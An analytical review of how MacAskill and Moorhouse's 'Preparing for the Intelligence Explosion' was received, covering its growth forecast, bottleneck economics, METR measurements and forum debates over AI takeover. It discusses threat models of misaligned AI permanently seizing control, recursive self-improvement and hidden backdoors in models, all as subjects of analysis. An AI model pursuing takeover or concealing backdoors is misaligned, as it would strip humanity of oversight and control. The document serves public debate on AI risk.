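# Reception and criticism of MacAskill and Moorhouse's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

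## The paper's argument and how it was received

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a paper by the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse about preparing for a period when artificial intelligence speeds up science and technology many times over. Forethought, the research institute where MacAskill works, published it on 11 March 2025, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv that June. The paper also serves as the institute's agenda, and Forethought's *Our research* page features it under the question "How should we navigate explosive AI progress?" MacAskill is one of the founders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and act on it. The movement calls its chosen fields of work cause areas.

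Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a skilled human, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at practically all of them. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid and sustained rise in the collective capabilities of AI systems. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. If alignment fails badly enough, misaligned systems could permanently take control from humanity, an outcome called an AI takeover.

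### The argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against a view they think is common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On this view, if alignment fails, humanity loses power for good, and if it succeeds, the aligned AI solves all the other problems. Their argument has four steps.

1. AI that can substitute for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade.
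2. Progress at that speed would raise many grand challenges besides AI takeover.
3. People cannot leave some of these challenges to a future aligned superintelligence, because the challenges arrive before it does or because the solutions work only if people agree on them beforehand.
4. So preparation must start now and cover more than alignment.

The first premise's benchmark, a century in a decade, means that the progress one would expect over the next 100 years happens in ten. The paper uses "technological" broadly to include scientific and intellectual advances. To illustrate the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would come in late 1925, people would walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first bomb test.

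MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, history would simply run the same course faster. But human thought and the calendars of parliaments and regulators would stay as slow as they are now. The second version of the thought experiment therefore keeps the same century of technological change but has everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

The forecast rests on an estimate that AI research effort is growing hundreds of times faster than human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the two will probably reach parity within two decades, and that a century's worth of progress in a decade is then more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow down. They give roughly even odds to a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI and progress accelerates because each doubling of research effort more than doubles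 output. Their forecast does not depend on this loop.

The grand challenges in the second premise are developments that force consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions during an intelligence explosion. The first on the list is AI takeover, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a substantial and neglected risk but discuss only briefly because other writers have covered it at length. They write mostly about problems that remain even if humanity avoids a takeover. For example, a dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might desert, and an automated army that follows every order would remove that check. Digital minds may deserve political rights, yet "one AI instance, one vote" would give power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. The list also includes new weapons, the ownership of resources in space, AI persuasion and the opportunities that sudden wealth would bring.

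Many of these problems are hardly about AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them with the problems of the Industrial Revolution, most of which had little to do with steam engines themselves. They also warn that fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, merging all AGI development into a single project might ease the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would concentrate power.

A reader could accept all of this and still work only on alignment, so the argument depends heavily on its third premise. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the objection that most of the challenges come after superintelligence. If it is misaligned, it takes over and the other challenges no longer matter; if it is aligned, people can ask it for help with them. They accept much of this. They say that searching for new drugs by hand today gains only the years until AI can search far better. They expect nanotechnology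 and technology for reshaping human preferences to arrive late in the explosion, so they think a few people should build up expertise in these but the main effort can wait.

Preventing human power grabs cannot be left to a later superintelligence. A group inside a government or an AI company could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, because a coup is easier when the AI is helping people who already hold some power. Once such a group has won, it will control the superintelligence, so nobody else can use it to restore the balance of power.

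Their other main case is an agreement the United States and China could make now, that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. For a country with a 20% chance of winning everything, a guaranteed 20% share has the same expected size, and a country that would rather not gamble its future prefers the guarantee. That preference lasts only while nobody knows who will win, because afterwards the winner is choosing between everything and something less. The example explains well why a deal would have to come early, but less well why the winner would keep to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede, when they discuss a similar promise by a leading power, that making it credible is "very challenging", though they hope AI will help.

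There are also more ordinary reasons to start early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and terms of office last for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may well have taken their posts long before. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by about 2027. Sometimes the useful early step is to delay something. For example, a temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System would leave time to ask a superintelligence how to govern space.

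MacAskill calls the resulting programme AGI preparedness, meaning work on the whole range of challenges AGI would bring, not alignment alone. Some of the proposals are concrete. Governments should remove the procurement and privacy rules that keep civil servants from using the best models. Developers should decide in advance what an AI does when a president's order may conflict with the constitution. Everyone should agree on a trigger point that marks the start of the explosion, such as when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the explosion through a strong lead for one group of countries, mandatory testing or, more surprisingly, starting it sooner so that its peak is gentler. They do not propose a Pause, meaning a deliberate, enforced halt or long slowdown in the development of the most capable AI.

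MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim certainty about any of this, but they put the odds of an intelligence explosion this century above one half and see a serious chance that it starts in the next ten years. They argue that much of the preparation would waste little if the explosion never came, and that waiting for proof is like shopping for home insurance once there is smoke in the kitchen. Their conclusion therefore depends less on exactly how likely an explosion is. The argument does not settle how much effort should shift away from preventing AI takeover, the question that drew the sharpest criticism.

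### Written responses

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" was posted for discussion on two online forums, one for effective altruists and one for the rationalist community, which has long argued about AI risk. The thread on the effective altruist forum drew 15 comments. One critic dominated it with an almost line-by-line critique, and Moorhouse replied at similar length. The critic mainly objected that takeover is so likely that it outweighs every other concern. The exchange was blunt but courteous, and too few other people joined in for it to represent the movement's opinion.

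The rationalists' thread had 17 comments and a milder tone, and no one in it attacked the argument as a whole. About a third of the comments were about the web page, including problems with its footnotes and why people had started building custom websites for white papers. The most useful comment concerned a claim that bears on the first premise, that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. The commenter noticed that the study cited for this claim had not yet been released. The evaluator METR published it soon afterwards.

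Two friendlier posts followed in November 2025. In *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) summarized the 61-page paper for a wider audience and judged its core thesis probably right, giving 60% odds of a century's growth in a single decade sometime in the next few decades. The blogger added some proposals, including a levy on space resources to pay for creating happy digital minds, and asked readers to consider donating to Forethought, arguing that it was basically the only group thinking about the aspects of an intelligence explosion other than alignment.

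This praise came from an interested party, as Bentham's Bulldog said openly that they hoped Forethought would hire them and that donations would make this more likely. In the comments, Yarrow Bouchard attacked both the forecast and the idea of AGI preparedness. Jordan Stone, a reader who defended space governance, disclosed having applied to Forethought as well.

The other post came from outside that circle. Andrew Knott, who leads an AI applications team at a small British technology consultancy, published "Preparing Despite Uncertainty" on 7 November 2025. It drew no comments. Knott drops the first premise and asks how much of the conclusion still holds if AGI is decades away. Knott argues that much of it does, because five of the grand challenges, including destructive technologies and the concentration of power, are already visible in weaker forms, and societies that mishandle them now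 will be worse off when AGI arrives. Knott also estimates that current models, given a year or two of integration work, could automate 50–60% of the consultancy's tasks. The post is a useful test of how far the paper's advice depends on its forecast, but it provides no evidence for the forecast itself.

### MacAskill's interviews

MacAskill made the case at greatest length in a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded. He defined AGI preparedness as taking seriously the prospect of human-level AI within a few years, and the very rapid technological change that might follow, then looking for neglected challenges about as important as AI takeover or engineered pandemics. He described two ways to find these challenges. One is to model the decade after human-level AI and see what problems arise. The other is to picture a good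 society after AGI and work backwards to how we might fail to reach it. He said the second has barely begun. Companies are racing to build AGI, yet he, a moral philosopher, said he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

Wiblin then raised the awkward fact that MacAskill had written an article some years earlier doubting that the present is an unusually important time, the so-called hinge of history. MacAskill had argued from what forecasters call the outside view that it would be a remarkable coincidence to live in the decisive time, out of all the times a person could live in, and that technological progress had been steady for a century. Taking the inside view means looking at the mechanism driving events instead. In January 2020, a forecaster taking the outside view would have noted that pandemics rarely upend the world, but anyone who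 took the virus's exponential growth seriously could see that this one would.

MacAskill said he had been informally checking which approach predicted better, and that a certain group of inside-view thinkers in his own community kept being right. He cited COVID and the date of its vaccine, solar power, and the scaling of AI. This is weak evidence because he kept no formal score, as he admitted with some regret, and people tend to remember the good predictions years later. Wiblin raised the common worry that inside-view reasoners talk themselves into arguments that merely sound good.

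His reasons specific to AI are stronger. Models were by then doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill that matters most for automating AI development. AI was also growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. If investment drives progress, that growth is a concrete reason to expect the next five or ten years to be unusual, and it answers the outside view with the same kind of reasoning that view relies on.

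He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, do not share many of his current views. They tend to reason from broad trends. Their disagreement weakens the appeal to track records, because their successes were scored, while he is relying on his memory of successes by the group he sides with.

MacAskill illustrated the danger with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and in the paper's version President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course. MacAskill argues that the weapons would arrive ten times faster while the people deciding about them would think no faster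 than before.

AI could advise leaders, but MacAskill expects governments to lag behind private companies, which he thinks will hand over decisions quickly. He cites privacy rules, procurement and doubts about the legitimacy of letting machines govern. When Wiblin wondered whether Congress could sit around the clock in shifts, MacAskill thought it might help a little but would fall far short. He avoided saying that faster progress is worse than slower progress, but he expects it to be too fast and would like to slow the intelligence explosion. He thought economic growth of around 10% a year seemed about right.

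His other appearances added less on the paper's themes. He discussed the paper for nearly two hours on Forethought's own podcast, ForeCast. The Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)* (2025), released on 14 November, was mainly about his later essay series *Better Futures*, but it returned to space governance and the danger of locking in the wrong values.

In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill told the political theorist Yascha Mounk that he ranks AI first among global risks, ahead of pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. He said that forecasters with good records expect AI to match humans across essentially all cognitive work in the early 2030s. He put the chance of losing control to misaligned AI, with mass violence or harm as a result, at between 1% and 10%, but said that many people he considers much smarter than himself would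 put it at about one in three.

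## Would AI compress a century of technology into a decade?

### The calculation

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on a comparison of two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, they multiply several trends from early 2025. Developers were increasing the computing power for their largest training runs 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given performance about three-fold a year, for a combined gain of more than ten-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse reckon that developers can use such a gain to cut the cost of running AI of the same ability about ten-fold a year. Prices are consistent with this, since the cost of matching a leading OpenAI model from late 2022 fell about 500-fold in under three years. The stock of chips for running models was also growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, the ten-fold and 2.5-fold gains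 mean that the population of AI workers at a fixed level of ability could grow 25-fold a year, or by 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate.

The gap matters little until AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers combined. The decade in the forecast begins soon after that point, not in 2025.

The next step is to ask how much extra effort a ten-fold speed-up takes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* borrows a formula from growth economics:

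growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. The exponent 0.75 accounts for duplicated work, so a hundred times as many researchers working in parallel get results only about 30 times as fast. The exponent 2.4 accounts for easy discoveries running out. To make technology advance ten times faster, research effort must jump 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, effort must increase about 620-fold in total, which averages to nearly doubling every year.

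In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing at parity, algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the chips for running models double each year. Research effort then grows five-fold a year, or ten million-fold over the decade, which the formula converts to more than 300 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the required growth from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, because experiments and equipment could slow research, and the scenario still exceeds it. Their summary gives the low case as ten billion-fold, but their table gives ten million-fold. Using the table's figure, the scenario exceeds the higher requirement by a factor of about a thousand, not a million.

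### Does the forecast need a feedback loop?

The conservative scenario contains no software feedback loop. A reader on the rationalist forum LessWrong doubted that the forecast could hold without one. MacAskill replied that such a loop requires AI to help improve AI, with gains that keep pace through many doublings of effort. Otherwise each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the burst of progress dies away. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It surely helped Xerox's staff to develop later photocopiers, but the effect faded almost at once.

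This definition resolves only part of the doubt, because the forecast still depends on a decade of fast software progress, even if that progress doesn't have to accelerate. Even in the conservative scenario, algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient in the ten years after training runs stop growing, and someone, presumably the AI researchers, has to find those improvements. If algorithms didn't improve and only the chips doubled each year, effort would grow about 1,000-fold over the decade. That is enough for the simple version of the calculation but well short of the 10,000-fold bar.

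### Experiments, equipment and trials

Research also requires building equipment, running experiments and waiting for results, and faster thinking doesn't by itself speed these up. MacAskill concedes much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that AI might invent thousands of drugs, but they would still have to go through human trials and regulators. An ideal trial of how diet in early life affects life expectancy would take 70 years.

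He gave three replies in that interview. The first is that people's thinking makes up most of research. He recalled an estimate that labour accounts for about 80% of research input and capital for 20%. The second is that the slowest field does not set the overall pace, because technological progress is a sum across fields, perhaps weighted by importance. The third is that the benchmark already includes diminishing returns, because any forecast of technology in 2125 already allows for ideas getting harder to find.

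The third reply works because the formula accounts separately for duplicated effort. The second is weaker than it looks, because a decade's progress could average out to a century's worth while coming mostly from mathematics, computer science and simulation. In the same interview, MacAskill doubted that knowing all of mathematics would change the world as much as the atomic bomb did. Some of the paper's grand challenges, such as AI persuasion and digital minds, need little more than software, but new weapons and space settlement need hardware and might not arrive within the decade if progress were this uneven.

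MacAskill and Moorhouse add that abundant AI labour would make each experiment more useful, because it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best experiments and analysing the data. But they concede in a footnote that if extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel, so that progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, a ten million-fold increase in effort produces growth of 19.6% a year. That is close enough to the roughly 15% needed for a ten-fold speed-up that "the case no longer seems clear", they write, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

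The first reply, the 80/20 split, leaves out how easily thinking can replace equipment, which matters more than the split itself. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, adding more of one input always increases output, though by less and less. Below 1, a shortage of either input eventually caps output.

As an illustration with figures that are not from the paper, suppose that labour has an 80% share and equipment 20%, and that research labour grows 1,000-fold while equipment stays fixed. Cobb-Douglas then gives a 251-fold rise in research input (1,000^0.8). With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research input is instead Y = 1/(0.8/L + 0.2/K), where L is labour and K is equipment, each relative to its starting level. Y can then never exceed five times its starting level, however large L grows.

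| Elasticity of substitution | Labour ×1,000, equipment fixed | Labour ×1,000, equipment ×10 | Ceiling with equipment fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 251-fold | 398-fold | none |
| 0.7 | 28-fold | 152-fold | 43-fold |
| 0.5 | just under 5-fold | 48-fold | 5-fold |

So the 80/20 split is compatible with either an explosion or a modest speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for equipment depends on the favourable row. Their footnote uses Cobb-Douglas with a labour share of 70%, under which a 620-fold rise in research input takes just under 10,000 times the labour, consistent with their threshold. If the elasticity were 0.7 or 0.5 and equipment stayed fixed, no amount of labour would raise research input 620-fold.

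Equipment would grow too. With practically unlimited labour and an 80/20 split, it would have to grow about 14-fold over the decade at an elasticity of 0.7, or 30% a year. At 0.5 it would have to grow more than 120-fold, or over 60% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like this from an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories that build more robots. In one of their examples, the stock of automated factories grows 1.75-fold every two years, which would be just enough at 0.7 but far too little at 0.5. In another, a $100,000 robot that replaces a $50,000-a-year worker and runs almost around the clock pays for itself in under six months. That would be enough at either elasticity, but it requires robots much more dextrous than those of 2025, whose dexterity the paper compares to that of an extremely drunk person.

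MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he is more confident in the industrial feedback loop than in the software one. Two factories make twice as many goods as one, and if those goods include AI that makes the next factories even slightly more efficient, growth accelerates. This is probably his best answer to the bottleneck objection, but it means the timing of a century's worth of progress depends on robots and construction as well as AI research.

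### Two general arguments against explosive growth

Neither of the two best-developed cases against this kind of forecast mentions the paper. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote one of them more than two years earlier. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt:

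- A claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s less than one, after inflation.
- A single bottleneck is enough to slow the process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become instant and the rest do not change, the whole runs only ten times faster.
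- Growth runs into limits of energy, capital and physics.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess, Go and weather prediction.

Thorstad argues against the most dramatic form of the software feedback loop and expressly sets weaker economic claims aside. Much of his case therefore does not apply to the paper's conservative scenario, which already assumes that ideas get harder to find and that training runs reach their limits. The fifth point also largely does not apply, because the scenario counts more copies of an AI and does not require each copy to be smarter. The point about bottlenecks does apply, for the reason given in the table.

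Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* has a different target. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The American economy spends about 20 times more on all labour than on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth much more. Epoch also thinks research is hard to automate. It judged that only six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks can be done with abstract reasoning alone. By the time AI can do the rest, it should be able to do most other jobs too.

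Epoch still expects growth to accelerate, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more, but disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about how this will happen. If Epoch is right, waves of automation will upend labour markets before science speeds up, and the public will have seen the change coming. That would weaken the paper's case for urgency more than its forecast, because MacAskill worries partly that the world does not know what is about to happen.

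### How far could software run ahead?

Epoch AI is more sceptical than the paper about the software loop. It had earlier found a self-sustaining loop about as likely as not, but that finding assumed that researchers' effort is the only input, and AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists have estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch calculates that a similar value in AI research would make the loop die out before software became ten times more efficient.

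Nobody knows how easily thinking can replace computing in AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that thinking replaces computing easily and an explosion is plausible. Their second model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. It gives −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Both estimates come from the same 27 data points, and for lack of data Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training.

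Later theory has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how a shortage of human labour, computing power or data could weaken the self-improvement loop, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model bottlenecks in computing power for experiments.

The most detailed estimates on the other side come from Tom Davidson, MacAskill's colleague at Forethought. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past gains in software that feedback could outrun diminishing returns. According to MacAskill, Davidson gives this feedback loop only even odds. If it happens, Davidson guesses that algorithms would become about 1,000 times more efficient before it stops, a jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The theoretical limit may be a billion-fold gain. A related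 Forethought analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, warns that it is a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserve little faith.

MacAskill's forecast for AI progress is moderate by the standards of this debate. In a later online dispute with Rob Bensinger, he guessed that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of AI progress at current rates would happen in one year. He gave a 10–20% probability to much larger jumps and said he could change his mind completely. His forecast covers only AI, so it is consistent with a century of general technological progress in a decade.

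When Wiblin asked for the best arguments against a large speed-up, MacAskill gave two, neither of which was among these bottlenecks. He said the strongest is that AI able to do everything a human scientist does may be very far away. AI might master mathematics while people remain the bottleneck elsewhere. The other was social resistance. Countries have held back from human cloning without a world government to stop them, and many small restrictions could slow AI in the same way. He expects such resistance to delay the change more than prevent it, as pressure against the restrictions builds up.

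### Measurements from 2026

The growth rates used in the calculation have held up. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Cheaper chips explain part of that fall. Dividing by the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip prices cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* leaves about 9.6-fold a year, close to the paper's assumption of tenfold.

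Evidence on how near parity is, which bears on MacAskill's first counterargument, is more mixed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on abilities that matter for AI research. METR rates each task by how long it takes people. In its original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. In the update, which adds much longer tasks, some abilities are still growing exponentially. MacAskill and Moorhouse had assumed a doubling every seven months, and therefore expected AI to manage many month-long tasks within three to six years. A four-month doubling would shorten that estimate considerably.

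The same update found models weaker in judgement than in coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's agents show a similar gap between carrying out research and directing it. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that much of their work is coding, troubleshooting and other implementation, while high-level planning is a small part and people still decide what needs doing. The paper's growth rates apply in full only once AI can do almost all of a researcher's thinking, which includes choosing what to investigate.

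The best evidence on the feedback loop comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

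Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without human help) less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was more cautious. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but only moderately raised his odds of an intelligence explosion after that. He thinks a doubling of speed from extra AI labour rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

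Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions Davidson's assumption that labour accelerated while the growth of computing did not. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and once Tadepalli allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but that is separate from the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli argues from incentives, not from Anthropic's accounts, but if he is right, the doubling is much weaker evidence about whether thinking can replace experiments.

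## Is preparing for other challenges a distraction from AI takeover?

Most critics in this part of the debate accept that an intelligence explosion is coming, and some expect a faster one than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. These critics doubt the argument's next two premises: that the explosion raises many problems worth working on besides takeover, and that people can't leave those problems to an aligned superintelligence. Greg Colbourn criticized the paper directly, but most of the others were responding to a memo MacAskill published later in 2025.

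### If takeover is the likely outcome

Colbourn, who campaigns for a Pause, dominated the paper's thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Colbourn's main complaint was that the paper assumes people can align superintelligence. Colbourn argued that nobody has shown this to be possible even in theory, and that the paper itself acknowledges reasonable arguments for expecting takeover by default. On Colbourn's view, if humans won't control superintelligence, problems about how they use it never arise. Colbourn put the chance of takeover at about 90%, attributed most of the remaining 10% to luck, and called for a global moratorium.

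Moorhouse agreed that anyone who believes this should focus on preventing takeover, but he argued that a risk doesn't deserve all the effort merely because it would ruin everything else. A car crash on the way to a wedding would undo all the preparations, yet couples don't spend their whole budget on car safety. Colbourn replied that crashes are rare, and changed the example so that one of the couple is about to join a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list consider a death trap. That version supports Colbourn, so the analogy can't resolve the disagreement without knowing how large the risk is.

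Colbourn asked people who put the chance of AI takeover at 10% what they think happens in the other 90% of cases. Moorhouse answered that people in the 1970s who rejected predictions of global collapse could not have named the inventions that would prevent it. Colbourn replied that those people at least had sound theoretical arguments, and that optimists about superintelligence do not. Moorhouse is right that failing to describe a good outcome is poor evidence for a bad one, but that gives no reason to expect a good one. Moorhouse thought humanity would more likely than not avoid a full takeover, but admitted having no informed view on whether engineers will ever understand AI failures well enough to build AI the way they build bridges.

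Moorhouse also suggested that the disagreement matters less than it seems. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 60% and another puts it at 1%. If the two kinds of work are equally tractable and neglected, preventing takeover is worth 60 times as much to the first person as to the second. Other work pays off only if there is no takeover, which the first person thinks is 40% likely and the second 99%, so it is worth about 0.4 times as much to the first person as to the second. This is a fair argument that the other work still has value, but anyone dividing a fixed budget has to compare the two kinds of work, and the two people's ratios differ by a factor of about 150 (60 ÷ 0.4).

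Colbourn also complained that the paper treats the explosion as inevitable and never mentions a pause or moratorium. The first complaint is wrong, because the forecast makes an explicit exception for a world that agrees to slow down. The second is fair in substance, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes ways of slowing the explosion, but none of them is a halt. Moorhouse said that he and Colbourn probably disagreed about how feasible and productive a pause would be, but conceded that perhaps the paper should have stressed more that pausing is an option.

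### The arithmetic of two risks

Seven months after the paper, MacAskill (2025) acknowledged in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that his case for working on other problems might look very weak to someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied that the case need not be weak even then.

Ord supposed a 90% chance of AI takeover and, if humanity avoids that, a 90% chance that it squanders most of the value of the future. The chance of a near-best future is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Eliminating either risk raises it to 10%. Halving both risks raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25%, and is probably easier than eliminating one.

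MacAskill agreed, but said he had been imagining someone who sees a 90% risk of takeover and expects the other problems to reduce the future's value by only half. With those numbers, eliminating the takeover risk preserves more value than halving both that risk and the loss from the other problems.

| | Ord's case | MacAskill's case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of takeover | 90% | 90% |
| Loss from other problems | 90% | 50% |
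| Result with no further work | 1% | 5% |
| Takeover risk eliminated | 10% | 50% |
| Other problems eliminated | 10% | 10% |
| Both halved | 30% | 41% |

Ord's results are chances of a near-best future, while MacAskill's are expected values as a share of the best possible value. MacAskill still favoured a mixed strategy, because halving both is probably easier than eliminating a 90% risk.

That is true, but it doesn't show where additional effort should go. In MacAskill's case, halving only the takeover risk raises the result from 5% to 27.5%, while halving only the other losses raises it to 7.5%. Work on the other problems would have to be about nine times as easy to be equally worthwhile. Ord's case avoids this because both risks are equally large. If takeover has a 10% chance, the top of MacAskill's range, and the other problems still cost half the future's value, halving those losses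 is worth nine times as much as halving the takeover risk. So the arithmetic supports a broad programme for people who share MacAskill's estimates, but gives much less support to one for people who put takeover at 90% and are more hopeful about what follows.

Both calculations also assume that people can increase the chance of a future with superintelligence but no takeover. Colbourn denies this. If the only way to prevent takeover is not to build superintelligence, then preventing takeover also removes most of the other problems, and the calculations have no second risk to multiply.

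Ord said the case for working only on takeover would also hold on the assumption that an AI which doesn't take over will solve humanity's other problems.

### If superintelligence settles everything else

RobertM, a commenter who works at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, holds a version of that view. RobertM believes that superintelligence almost necessarily takes control away from humans, for good or ill, so the outcome depends on whether the superintelligence is friendly. On this view, preserving democracy or shaping an AI's character matters only if it helps to bring about a friendly one. RobertM also thinks takeover far more likely than MacAskill does, but said this was not the reason for disagreeing.

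RobertM gave little probability to futures that lose more than a tenth of their value but not nearly all of it. RobertM first defined "nearly all" as 99.99%, then lowered it to 90%. If such futures are unlikely, there is little to gain from improving a world that has already survived. RobertM allowed some exceptions. For example, someone who expects superintelligence to dominate the future but thinks takeover is less likely should want a few people to ask whether animal torture could continue under an aligned superintelligence, and whether anything done beforehand could prevent it.

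A commenter, calebp, disagreed and thought that work on democracy, AI persuasion and coups was probably more useful at the margin than additional safety research for getting through the explosion. For calebp, this depended more on the shape of the explosion than on the odds of takeover. If AI becomes superintelligent before it can do any useful work on coordination, defence or strategy, only its goals matter. But how people use AI also matters if there is a long period when it is powerful and they still direct it.

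RobertM asserted the central claim without arguing for it, and acknowledged this in a footnote. Even if the claim is true, human power grabs remain a concern, because a group that had already seized a government or an AI company would choose the superintelligence's goals. RobertM could accept this and classify work on preventing power grabs as alignment or safety. Lightcone already works on AI tools for better reasoning, which are on MacAskill's list, because RobertM thinks they improve the odds of survival. The disagreement is wider over space governance and the rights of digital minds, which matter mostly for what happens after a successful transition.

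### If the problems need decades

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, takes the other problems seriously but doubts that anyone can solve them all without a Pause lasting perhaps several decades. He argues that protecting the welfare of AI systems may require understanding consciousness, and that the economics of AGI may favour concentrated power whatever people do. Defending people against AI persuasion may require a theory of how philosophy makes progress, and work in comparable fields has taken decades or longer.

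Wei Dai also worried that people in a new movement would come to depend for their livelihoods, status and identities on having good solutions, or solutions they believed were good. They would then find it harder to admit that the problems needed more time, and a consensus for pausing would become harder to build. MacAskill's reply did not address this. The worry is reasonable, though it applies equally to alignment researchers and to people who campaign for a Pause.

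MacAskill said he favours slowing the explosion, and in particular pausing at human-level AI. But he preferred to ask how much good each extra month does, rather than whether a problem can be "solved". He thought the first months do the most good. If the value of time grows with its logarithm, stretching the explosion from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and is far easier to achieve. He thought early months matter even more than this implies, because the gain from solving a problem is limited and because even short delays keep people from being taken by surprise.

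He also listed ways to make progress without slowing down. Researchers could prepare AI systems to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would, companies could check their models for hidden backdoors, and governments could agree that AI must obey the law.

Wei Dai answered that a good future may require several solutions at once, which changes the shape of the curve. To illustrate, suppose the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is

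f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of failure starts at one half and halves every ten years. If there are four such independent problems, the chance of solving all four is f(x)^4, where f(x) is the chance of solving one.

| Length of pause | One problem, f | All four problems, f^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 20 years | 0.875 | 0.59 |

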